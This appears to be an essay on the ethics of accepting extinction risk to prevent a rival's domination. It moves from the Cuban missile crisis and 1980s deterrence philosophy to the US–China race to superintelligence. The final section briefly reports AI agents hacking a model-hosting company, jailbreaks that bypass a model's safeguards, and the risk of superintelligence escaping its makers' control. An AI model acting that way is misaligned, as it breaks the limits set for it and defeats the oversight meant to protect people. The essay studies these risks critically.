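Kennedy's and Khrushchev's letters are very similar. On 22 October, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he worried most that Moscow would misjudge American "will and determination". Khrushchev replied on 23 October that the American measures were a serious threat to peace. On 24 October he wrote that if American ships broke the rules of navigation, his government would take the measures it considered "necessary and adequate in order to protect our rights".

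In *Cold War and Counterrevolution*, the journalist Richard Walton (1972) accused Kennedy of consciously risking catastrophe without sufficient reason. The Americans called the missiles in Cuba offensive and their own missiles in Turkey defensive, the Russians did the reverse, and Walton found the parallel "exact". He quotes a statement from September 1962 in which the Soviets complained that the United States claimed a right to bases around the Soviet Union but allowed nobody else the same "even for defense". Kennedy's one fair reply was that the Soviet Union had installed its missiles secretly while assuring him that it would not. That deception was a good reason to distrust the Soviet government, but it did not make a missile in Cuba more threatening than the same missile in Turkey.

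Robert Kennedy asked in his memoir of the crisis what could give "this government or any government" the moral right to bring all peoples under the shadow of nuclear destruction. Asking this of any government leads to the symmetry argument. Suppose a government may risk extinction because its values are much better than its rival's. The rival's leaders believe the same about their own values, often just as sincerely. If that belief is enough to justify the risk, it justifies both sides, and neither can complain when the other acts on it. An American who accepted a one-in-three risk of war for freedom could object to Castro's values, but not to the form of his reasoning.

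The obvious reply is that one side may be right. The Allies were right about Nazi Germany, and the sincerity of many Nazis didn't change that. A defender of the gamble can therefore change the rule to permit the risk only to a government whose values *really are* better. This is fair for judging past decisions, but a government can follow the rule only by acting on what it believes, and both governments believe that they qualify.

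Evidence can help to some extent. Hook's comparison of how England and the Soviet Union treated their critics is one example, since a country that tolerates criticism is more likely to discover its mistakes. But even a well-supported belief should leave some room for error. Suppose a government is sure its rival's future would be worth half as much as its own. Then r is 0.5, and the simple formula allows a 50% risk if holding back carries no danger. If the government is only 80% sure, and thinks the rival's future would otherwise be worth 1.5 times as much as its own, the average r is 0.7 and the limit falls to 30%.

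Would being right help if both sides acted on the rule? Suppose two powers are evenly matched, and the worse one's future really is worth half as much as the better one's. Each can take a gamble that has a 20% chance of causing extinction. If humanity survives, a side that gambled alone is certain to prevail, while each side has an even chance if both gambled or neither did. If both gamble and the risks are independent, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the chance of extinction is 36%.

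| Who gambles | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that the better side prevails, given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Only the better side | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Only the worse side | 80% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Both | 64% | 50% | 0.48 |

The better side does best if it gambles alone. But if both sides gamble, the result is much worse than if neither does, and having better values doesn't prevent this. If the worse side values its rival's future at half of its own, its table mirrors the better side's, so it has the same reason to gamble. Each side does better by gambling, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither gambled. Roussel and colleagues found a similar trap in their model of states racing to build superintelligence.

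Changing r does not remove the problem. Mutual gambling between equals destroys 36% of the expected value however bad the rival is, as long as the two futures are on average better than extinction. It could be better than mutual restraint only if the better side were also more likely to win. If the rival's future were worth nothing, for example, mutual gambling would have to give the better side more than a 78% chance of prevailing. Free societies may well be stronger in the long run, as Hook hoped, but that strength should also help them without the gamble.

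The argument for restraint is weakest against a rival who will gamble regardless. In the table, the better side then gets 0.48 by gambling too and 0.40 by holding back. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the rival would change its conduct in response, as it did in 1962. Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) quotes the historian Michael Dobbs as concluding that by the end of the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev "were pretty much on the same side", because both were trying to get out of it. Many years later Castro, whose country was the likely battlefield, credited Kennedy with courage for resisting his military's pressure to attack.

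### Ten crises

The same arithmetic applies when one government gambles repeatedly. A 5% risk of extinction may seem acceptable once, but the chance of surviving ten such risks is about 60% (0.95^10), so the total risk is about 40%. In the first section's example, the break-even risk was 24%. A government that compared each crisis separately with that limit would approve all ten, although their combined risk is far above it. If it expects to need ten gambles to keep the rival out, it should count all ten before taking the first. Risks it has already survived no longer count, but surviving them doesn't make the next one smaller.

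The totals are higher for nuclear war than for extinction. Ten crises like the one in 1962 would carry about a 10% chance of war at Bundy's odds of one in 100 each, about 65% at Hellman's minimum of 10% each, and about 98% at the lower of Kennedy's odds. Hellman also estimated that the risk of a major nuclear war was roughly 1% a year in ordinary times between the end of the Cold War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He compares this to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years. This rough estimate is based partly on the absence of any such war in sixty years and partly on his judgement that humanity would be unlikely to survive ten more Cuban crises.

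A long peace is some evidence that the risk was low, but how each crisis ended also matters. Hellman imagines a coin that has landed on tails, meaning peace, every time. If it fell flat at once on each toss, it is probably weighted towards tails. But he writes that in 1962 it teetered on its edge, which suggests a higher risk than the long peace alone would.

These totals assume that each crisis is as dangerous as the last. Leaders may become more careful after a near miss, but they can also learn the wrong lesson. About two weeks after Khrushchev backed down, a Pentagon office produced a study of why he had done so. Its staff did not know that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey, and they concluded that the threat of "serious military action" had succeeded. According to the National Security Archive, this became the American authorities' leading lesson from the crisis.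 An official who believed it would have had good reason to threaten again, unaware that the secret concession had helped to prevent a war.

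## Philosophers calculate the risks of nuclear deterrence

By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had practised deterrence for about thirty years, each trying to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Many people in the West grew more afraid of war after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 and Ronald Reagan won the American presidency. In June 1982, 700,000 people demonstrated for peace in New York's Central Park. Intellectuals responded by writing about deterrence, according to *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (Lackey, 1986).

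Philosophers took up the choice that had divided Hook and Russell. The West risked a war that might end humanity if it kept its nuclear weapons, and Soviet domination if it gave them up alone. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of either disaster, so the philosophers also had to ask how to choose without such estimates.

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny (1985) sets out and rejects a typical calculation in favour of keeping nuclear weapons. The calculation assumes that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as communist domination, that disarming unilaterally makes domination virtually certain, and that deterrence carries no more than a 1% risk of war. On those assumptions, deterrence is ten times the better bet. If the war means extinction, r is 0.9, because domination would be a tenth as bad and so destroy a tenth of the future's value.

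The 1% chance of war in this calculation has no stated time period. If it is 1% a year, the chance of war within thirty years is about 26%, and the expected loss from deterrence is more than twice the loss from certain domination. A defender of deterrence therefore needs an estimate of the total risk over the life of the policy, and no such estimate was available in the 1980s.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

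The American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for people who can't put reliable figures on how bad or how likely the possible outcomes are, but can confidently rank them. He thought they should choose the option "that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", and called this the disaster avoidance principle. Jefferson McMahan (1986) quotes the rule in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, from Kavka's 1980 paper *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice*.

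Kavka considered nuclear war a worse disaster than Soviet domination. But he thought nuclear war was less likely if the West kept its weapons than Soviet domination was if the West gave them up. He concluded that deterrence was the better policy, even though it carried a greater risk of nuclear war than disarmament did.

He did not think the usual rules could handle this choice. Calculating expected value required numbers that nobody had. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probability, so it could require a government to accept near-certain domination to avoid a tiny chance of war.

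The principle has limits. Kavka conceded that if deterrence was very likely to end in war, avoiding both disasters would be "a rather forlorn hope", and it would make more sense to aim for the smaller one. The two disasters must also be similar in size. A patient choosing between a 5% chance of dying and a 6% chance of losing a finger would be foolish to risk death just because its probability is lower.

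McMahan found another problem with Kavka's comparison, which covers only the main risk of each policy. Deterrence might also end in domination, and disarmament might also end in nuclear war, so we have to add both risks for each policy to know which has the smaller total chance of disaster.

Invented figures illustrate McMahan's point and show how much depends on the rule. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of Soviet domination. Disarmament carries a 0.5% chance of extinction, perhaps through a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a 30% chance of domination. Here r is an average that allows for the chance that Soviet rule would eventually end.

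| | Deterrence | Disarmament | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 2% | 0.5% | Disarmament |
| Chance of Soviet domination | 5% | 30% | Deterrence |
| Chance of either disaster | 7% | 30.5% | Deterrence |
| Expected value if r = 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.845 | Deterrence |
| Expected value if r = 0.94 | 0.977 | 0.977 | Equal |
| Expected value if r = 0.99 | about 0.980 | 0.992 | Disarmament |

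Kavka's principle favours deterrence by a wide margin, with a total risk of 7% against 30.5% for disarmament. But the order of the four risks alone does not guarantee this result. The order would be the same if domination were 12% likely after disarmament and 10% likely under deterrence, and extinction were 9% likely under deterrence and 1% likely after disarmament. The totals would then be 19% for deterrence and 13% for disarmament, so Kavka's principle would favour disarmament.

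On the table's figures, disarmament minimises the risk of extinction, but it does not always have the higher expected value. Deterrence adds 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 25 points of domination risk, so it has the higher expected value only if domination would destroy more than 6% of the future's value (1.5 divided by 25), which means r must be below 0.94.

Each of the other two rules implicitly sets how bad domination would be. Minimising the total chance of disaster always gives the same result as maximising expected value with r set to 0, which makes domination as bad as extinction. Minimising the chance of extinction gives the same result as setting r to 1, which makes domination no loss. Kavka did not believe that the two disasters were equally bad, and his principle is a reasonable guide only if treating them as equally bad does not change the choice.

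### Lackey counts the dead

Douglas Lackey, who later criticised Russell's ultimatum, reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka in a 1982 article, *Missiles and Morals*. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises the argument. Lackey compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fired, with the most likely one after American disarmament, a Soviet attack on a country that could not fire back. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

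Measured by lives lost, deterrence is the better policy only if a two-sided war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a Soviet attack after disarmament. If the chance of such an attack were 15%, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1%, and Lackey did not believe it was that safe.

A defender of deterrence could accept the fifteen-to-one ratio but dispute the probabilities. Some defenders thought a Soviet attack on a disarmed West was nearly certain. If the chance of attack was 90%, deterrence would only have to keep the risk of war below 6%. McMahan thought an attack was much less likely, because the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack a disarmed United States. The Soviet government might still try to force a surrender, but it could do this with a threat or a few limited strikes.

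If McMahan is right, the main danger after disarmament is domination, which Lackey's ratio leaves out. Lackey thought deaths were the most important consequence, and he discussed nuclear blackmail separately in the 1982 article. Someone who considers lasting Soviet rule nearly as bad as extinction could therefore accept all of Lackey's casualty estimates and still prefer deterrence.

Lackey also objected that the nuclear powers were endangering everyone else. He calculated that the five countries practising deterrence held only 33% of the world's population. He compared deterrence with American driving, supposing that drivers killed 20,000 other people a year and that a nuclear war would kill 200 million people outside the United States. On those figures, deterrence would have to last 10,000 years without a catastrophe to be no deadlier than driving. He did not think anyone could honestly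 believe that it would.

### The last one per cent

Lackey argued that a small chance of many deaths can be as bad as one certain death. He imagined a dictator with a hundred captives. The dictator will either execute one of them, chosen by lot, or hold a draw with a 1% chance that he executes them all. Each captive has a 1% chance of dying either way, so Lackey thought a captive would have little reason to prefer one option to the other.

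But suppose the captives are the last people on Earth. If the dictator executes one, the other ninety-nine can have children, whereas his second option carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Counting deaths does not capture this difference.

Derek Parfit illustrated the same difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could be the ancestors of almost everyone who will ever live.

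The American writer Jonathan Schell had drawn a similar distinction two years earlier in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which popularised the idea that nuclear war could end the human species. According to The New York Review of Books, he argued that such a war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life impossible. To separate the death of the species from the deaths of its members, Schell imagined a world that slowly emptied because nobody was born to replace the dead. The species would end although "not one life would have been shortened by a single day".

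Schell concluded that we have "no right to gamble" with extinction. He compared the stake to an infinite quantity, and wrote that however small the risk, "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He thought that, morally, we should treat the possibility that a nuclear war would end humanity as if it were a certainty.

This is very close to Jonas's prohibition and has a similar difficulty. In the table, disarmament also carries some risk of extinction. If half a per cent of infinity is as large as two per cent of it, Schell's argument gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk. He could reply that the mathematics was only an analogy and that we should reduce the risk of extinction as far as we can, but then probabilities do matter. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) was more cautious about Schell's warning, and found value in describing the worst that could happen "even if it is far from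 probable".

The probability that a nuclear war would cause extinction remained uncertain. McMahan wrote in spring 1983 that most scientists thought extinction unlikely even after a large nuclear war. He later added that scientists had come to take the possibility much more seriously because of the new theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from a war blocks the sunlight.

### McMahan on future generations

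McMahan used the value of future generations to argue that the United States should unilaterally give up its nuclear weapons and rely on non-nuclear defence, for example by strengthening its conventional forces. He claimed that deterrence had a significant chance of causing a nuclear war within about thirty years, and that giving it up would not raise the chance of Soviet domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. He thought the lower risk of war justified the higher risk of domination because war would be much worse.

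There was some evidence that deterrence was dangerous. Kenny describes how, in 1979, an operator's mistake at the American air defence headquarters caused a false warning of a nuclear attack, and fighters took off from three bases. Several months later, a failed computer chip caused another false warning, and crews prepared about 100 bombers for take-off. People discovered both errors in time. These incidents show one way an accidental war could have started, but not how likely it was.

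With the figures in the table, McMahan's argument fails, because the West would accept 25 extra percentage points of domination risk to remove 1.5 points of extinction risk. He would probably have rejected those figures, because he thought that a threatened United States could rebuild its weapons, that other countries might build their own, and that the Soviet Union would find a large and hostile American population almost impossible to control. If deterrence instead carries a 5% risk of each disaster, and disarmament carries a 1% risk of extinction and a 10% risk of domination, disarmament is better unless r is below 0.2.

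McMahan focused mostly on the claim that extinction would be much worse for future generations than Soviet rule. He had to address the same difficulty that the argument from consent faces: extinction would leave no future generations to complain, whereas people born under Soviet rule could complain about it.

McMahan answered with an argument from Parfit about who those future people would be. Soviet domination would change whom people met and married, and when they had children. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would never have been born if the West had stayed free, so they could not say that domination had made them worse off if their lives were worth living.

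Any objection to Soviet domination on behalf of future generations must therefore be about how good the world would be, rather than about harm to particular people. McMahan thought that, by this standard, the existence of future generations must matter more than their freedom from Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

He also argued that giving somebody a good life benefits them. It would be wrong to have a child whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than no life, and the best explanation is that this would harm the child. If creating a miserable person harms that person, then creating a happy person must benefit them, and we have some reason to benefit people.

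That can't be the whole explanation of why extinction is bad. If humanity could settle a second planet and double its numbers, failing to do so might deny life to as many people as extinction would, yet it seems far less terrible. McMahan answered that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of what living people do. Soviet rule would have damaged human culture too, but not ended it. This is a reason to put r above 0, but it doesn't establish how far above.

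One of McMahan's own examples suggests that domination would be worse than he allowed. He imagined a policy that would give living people small benefits but permanently lower the quality of life in the distant future. Because the policy would also change who was born, nobody would ever be worse off because of it. McMahan still thought it would clearly be wrong. Permanent Soviet rule would be a lasting decline of this kind, so his concern for future generations is also a reason to prevent it. His argument therefore depends heavily on his remark that Soviet rule would not last forever.

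McMahan allowed that a third policy, which he called minimal deterrence, might be safer than either full deterrence or full disarmament. The United States would keep only the smallest arsenal that could reliably prevent a nuclear attack. A war with fewer weapons would be less likely to end humanity, and he thought the smaller arsenal might deter just as well. The United States could also see how the Soviet Union responded before disarming completely. If he was right, a calculation that compares only full deterrence with full disarmament omits a policy that might be better than both.

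### Does the size of the future settle it?

Parfit's comparison suggests that we should minimise the risk of extinction whenever very many people might live in the future. The difference between two political systems may seem small beside the trillions of lives that could depend on humanity's survival. But if the rival's control were permanent, those trillions of people would live under it.

Suppose the future will hold 100 trillion people if humanity survives, and that Soviet rule would make each life worth 10% less. In the table, deterrence adds 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk, an expected loss of 1.5 trillion lives. It also removes a 25% chance of losing a tenth of the future's value, which is equivalent to saving 2.5 trillion lives. Deterrence is therefore better, as expected when r is 0.9. If the future will hold only 100 billion people, both amounts are a thousand times smaller,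 but their ratio is the same, so deterrence is still better.

The size of the future multiplies both losses, so it cancels out when we compare them. It makes both much more important than the interests of people alive today, but we still need r to know which loss is larger.

This reply depends on the tyranny lasting as long as humanity does. If the tyranny ends, a longer future brings r closer to 1 and strengthens the case for minimising the risk of extinction. Even a regime with only a 1% chance of falling in each century would last 10,000 years on average, about a hundredth of a million-year future. That would put r at about 0.99, and disarmament would be the better option in the table.

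A supporter of deterrence who relies on the very long future therefore needs a real chance that Soviet rule would never end. If endless rule would be worth nothing, and we ignore the harm from rule that ends, that chance must be above 6%. The regime would also have to become ever more secure, because with a constant chance of collapse, however small, it would almost certainly fall eventually.

The reply can also fail because r may depend on how many people live. A regime that kept the population small, or never allowed people to settle other planets, might prevent most of the lives a free humanity would have created. A huge potential future would then lower r and strengthen the case against the rival. But someone who values humanity's mere survival much more than how well people live will put r close to 1 whatever the population.

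Some people deny that we have any reason to create happy lives, so they do not count the trillions of people who would never be born as a loss from extinction. They may still think it wrong to create people whose lives are worse than nothing. If so, a very large future gives them a strong reason to risk extinction to prevent a tyranny that would make most lives that bad. Such a regime would have to be far worse than the Soviet Union of the 1980s.

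Finally, the cancellation makes no sense if the future is literally infinite, as in Schell's analogy. Both policies then have an infinite expected loss, and we can't use ordinary arithmetic to determine which is larger.

### Kenny's objection to the threat

Kenny doubted that anyone should settle the question by calculating. He disputed the slogan "better dead than red" partly by pointing to people already living under communism. When the Polish government imposed martial law in the early 1980s, he noted, nobody supposed that Poles wanted the West to end their suffering by dropping a nuclear bomb on Warsaw. This is good evidence that life under Soviet domination was better than death, but weaker evidence about r, because Poles could still hope for change, which came within a decade.

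Kenny's main objection was that nuclear deterrence requires people to be willing to commit mass murder. A president may privately intend never to retaliate, but the officers who operate the missiles must be ready to kill millions of civilians if the order comes. Kenny thought that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to be willing to do it, even on a condition that one hopes will never arise. He wrote that anyone who still thinks it right to retaliate after deterrence fails is "a man with murder in his heart".

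Kenny complained that people discussed the risk of war as though war were a storm or a flood, when part of the risk came from what their own governments might do. He compared them to a husband who wants to end an affair but keeps going to places where he is likely to meet his lover. The husband can't treat the chance that he will give in as bad luck.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argued that it can be right to intend nuclear retaliation even when retaliating would be wrong. He described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack, or blackmail leading to world domination, only if it really intends to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would stop the attackers from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout, ash and dust might destroy the human race. Kavka thought the nation would then have conclusive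 moral reasons not to retaliate, but that it was still right to form the intention beforehand because doing so would very probably prevent the attack.

Kavka thus accepted a small risk of extinction to keep the rival from attacking, but he would not risk extinction after an attack to keep the rival from ruling the world. His argument applies only when enormous harm and serious injustice are likely without the threat, and the risk of having to carry it out is small. He admitted that few real situations would fit this description, since a government can often bluff.

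Kavka himself also pointed out a practical problem. A rational and morally good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it, and so is in "the prison of his own virtue". The threat may therefore depend on leaders who would retaliate for bad reasons, or on military arrangements that nobody can stop in time. Both make retaliation more likely if deterrence fails.

Kenny also thought the risks favoured disarmament. He adapted Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. At worst, deterrence could end in nuclear devastation and disarmament in Russian domination. Because devastation would be so much worse, he thought we should reject deterrence, whatever the probabilities.

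This is maximin again, and it cannot be used to choose between the policies in the table, since extinction is the worst possible result of both. Kenny thought that a disarmed country could always avoid an attack by surrendering. Surrender might remove most of that country's own risk, but it would not prevent a war between other powers. Lackey, who also favoured disarmament, criticised Kenny for neglecting the probabilities. An argument that ignores them would be a poor guide if disarmament made a Soviet attack nearly certain, as some defenders of deterrence believed.

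Lackey traced their disagreement to two kinds of moral theory. The aim in one is to have as few murders in the world as possible, while the aim in the other is for each person to choose not to be a murderer, even if more murders result. Kenny relied on the second without defending it, saying that it is "better to undergo wrong than to do wrong", a principle he traced to Socrates.

The difference affected what Kenny proposed. He would have scrapped most Western nuclear weapons but kept a few submarines as a safeguard against blackmail, with crews under standing orders never to fire at cities. Lackey replied that a few submarines carried enough explosive power to cause a nuclear winter, and that the crews' training might fail in a crisis. For somebody who cares most about preventing extinction, making the weapons impossible to fire matters more than the crews' attitude to firing them.

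### Finnis, Boyle and Grisez on incomparable evils

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez agreed with Kenny that deterrence involves a wrongful intention to kill innocent people. They also argued that nobody can add up the consequences of keeping or abandoning it, because life, freedom and justice are different kinds of good and there is no common unit for measuring a loss of one against a loss of another. If they are right, r has no correct value, and weighing outcomes cannot prove either "better red than dead" or its opposite.

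We can compare extinction with tyranny without a common unit. Extinction destroys all of these goods, just as it destroys both the existence and the essence of humanity that Jonas wanted to protect. It is therefore the worse outcome, unless life under the tyranny is worse than no life.

But a government cannot use that ranking alone to decide whether to accept 1.5 more points of extinction risk in order to remove 25 points of domination risk. It also has to decide how much worse extinction is than domination, and the objection is much harder to answer on this point. A defender of the calculation can say that any government that chooses a policy is making such a trade, whether or not it admits to having a number in mind. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez could reply that making a choice does not prove there was a correct measure behind it. Their own conclusion did not need such a measure, because they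 held that the West had to renounce its nuclear deterrent even if Soviet domination followed.

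## Racing China to superintelligence

Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the question is whether to build it before a rival does, whereas the nuclear debates of the 1980s were about weapons that both sides already had. This is closer to Compton's problem in 1942, because the invention that would stop the rival from gaining control might also kill everyone. The rival is now China, and government officials and the heads of AI companies are among those who say the United States must win the race.

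### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most influential arguments for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists, each smarter than the smartest human, who could make decades of military progress in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20- to 30-year technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

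Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles before launch. If China's Communist Party had this lead, it could conquer other countries and lock in its rule at home with robot police and soldiers that never disobey. He admits that the party might use superintelligence responsibly and leave other countries alone, but he does not want to rely on that.

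Aschenbrenner also partly answers the symmetry argument, which says that a rival can justify the same gamble by the same belief in its own values. He says that he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. A defender of one-party rule could not easily say the same. But a democracy that completely dominated everyone else would have removed some of the competition that helps it notice its mistakes.

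Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, has made a similar case. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which he called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", apparently meaning a lasting form of the dominance the United States had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 2026 essay, he described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This leaves open what a government should do if it cannot do both.

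American officials have also described AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly in the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

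### Accepting risk and reducing it

People who want the United States to win make two claims. One is that keeping China from dominating the world is worth some extra risk of extinction. The other is that an American lead makes extinction less likely, because it gives the United States time to make its systems safe. If the second claim is right, there is no trade-off, because the chance of extinction is lower if the United States pushes ahead (p) than if it holds back (q). Russell claimed the same advantage for his ultimatum in the 1940s.

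Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of the first claim. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own country's survival will choose the 10% risk over the 20% one.

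Someone who cares about humanity as a whole might choose differently. Suppose that losing control means extinction, that China would run the same 10% risk, and that a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 1. Building it is then worth 0.9, and holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.18r, where r is the value of a Chinese-led future relative to an American-led one. The United States should build only if r is below about 0.56, so a person who puts r at two-thirds should refuse, on the same estimates of risk.

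Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected officials to find the first claim tempting. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, they recalled the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". They wrote that if several countries did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

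The advocates mostly make the second claim. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a two-month lead would have to rush, for fear that its rival would finish first. A country with a two-year lead could use up part of it, for example by stopping for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that if American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they will feel more pressure to release models without proper safety tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

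This argument requires the leading country to use some of its lead for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that six more months of safety work would halve that risk. A country two years ahead could do the work, cut the risk to 10%, and still finish eighteen months before its rival. If it skips the work, the risk stays at 20% despite its lead.

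The leader must therefore be willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals. Officials who have spent years arguing that every month counts may also find it hard to give up six months of the lead.

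A country can gain a lead by speeding up its own laboratories or by slowing down its rival's, and which it chooses matters too. Most of what Anthropic proposes would slow China. It wants the United States to stop people smuggling advanced chips into China and to prevent Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres. It also wants to end "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory uses fake accounts to collect the outputs of a competitor's model and trains its own model on them. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

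Measures like these do not require American companies to be less careful. They could lengthen the lead with little extra risk of extinction, unless they provoke China into a greater effort or a conflict. Building faster at home uses up the time that the lead is supposed to provide. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims about them, but many of the objections to racing do not apply to its main proposal.

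Those objections are strongest against racing as defined in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), where a government acts mainly to reach AGI first, avoids any rule that might slow its own companies, and tries to slow its competitors. Supporters of racing can reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slower development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also involves testing whether a system is dangerous, and the tests are of little use if nobody will stop when a system fails them.

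They add that things could still go badly wrong even if the technical problem were solved. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, a rival might start a war, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Preventing these outcomes requires laws and agreements, which take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, it is hard to justify going as fast as possible.

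The more careful the rival is, the safer it is to hold back. According to Anthropic, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. An American government centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

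These results suggest that q may be high, but they mainly concern people misusing AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system would escape its makers' control, and American systems have raised that concern too. As evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules, Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

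### Would the advantage be decisive?

If superintelligence arrived gradually, a country a few months behind might still be able to defend itself. It would lose influence, but the winner would not gain lasting control of the world. The chance of such control, l, would then be low, and preventing it would justify little extra risk of extinction.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is quite possible. They suggest that an AI system at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and robots that could build them quickly have been slow to arrive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

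The leader might also lose its lead if a rival stole the finished model. People generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Aschenbrenner agrees that their security is poor. He thinks that unless it improves, China could steal an American model and then overtake the United States by being less cautious, so he concludes that the companies must secure their secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies can reach the highest security levels soon.

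Aschenbrenner's best reply is that progress might suddenly accelerate. If AI systems did most of the research on better AI systems, AI could go from roughly human-level to far more capable in a few months. Even a short lead could then be decisive, because a rival might not have time to catch up or steal anything.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and use it to argue against racing. If progress is that fast, a method that keeps one generation of AI under control may fail on the next, leaving little time to find another. And an AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The assumption that makes losing the race so frightening therefore also makes winning it more dangerous, so an advocate who raises l has to raise p as well.

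Racing China must also raise the risk of war, because a rival who believed the United States was about to become invincible would have a strong reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

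They take no position on how likely anyone is to lose control, so their argument cannot show that racing is wrong for every value of r. It does show that anyone who assumes a decisive advantage when counting the benefits of racing must also assume it when counting the dangers.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were clearly improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

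### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China would make extraordinary efforts once the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, though he did not say it was already racing. He thought it could then compete by building faster and stealing what it lacked. In the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

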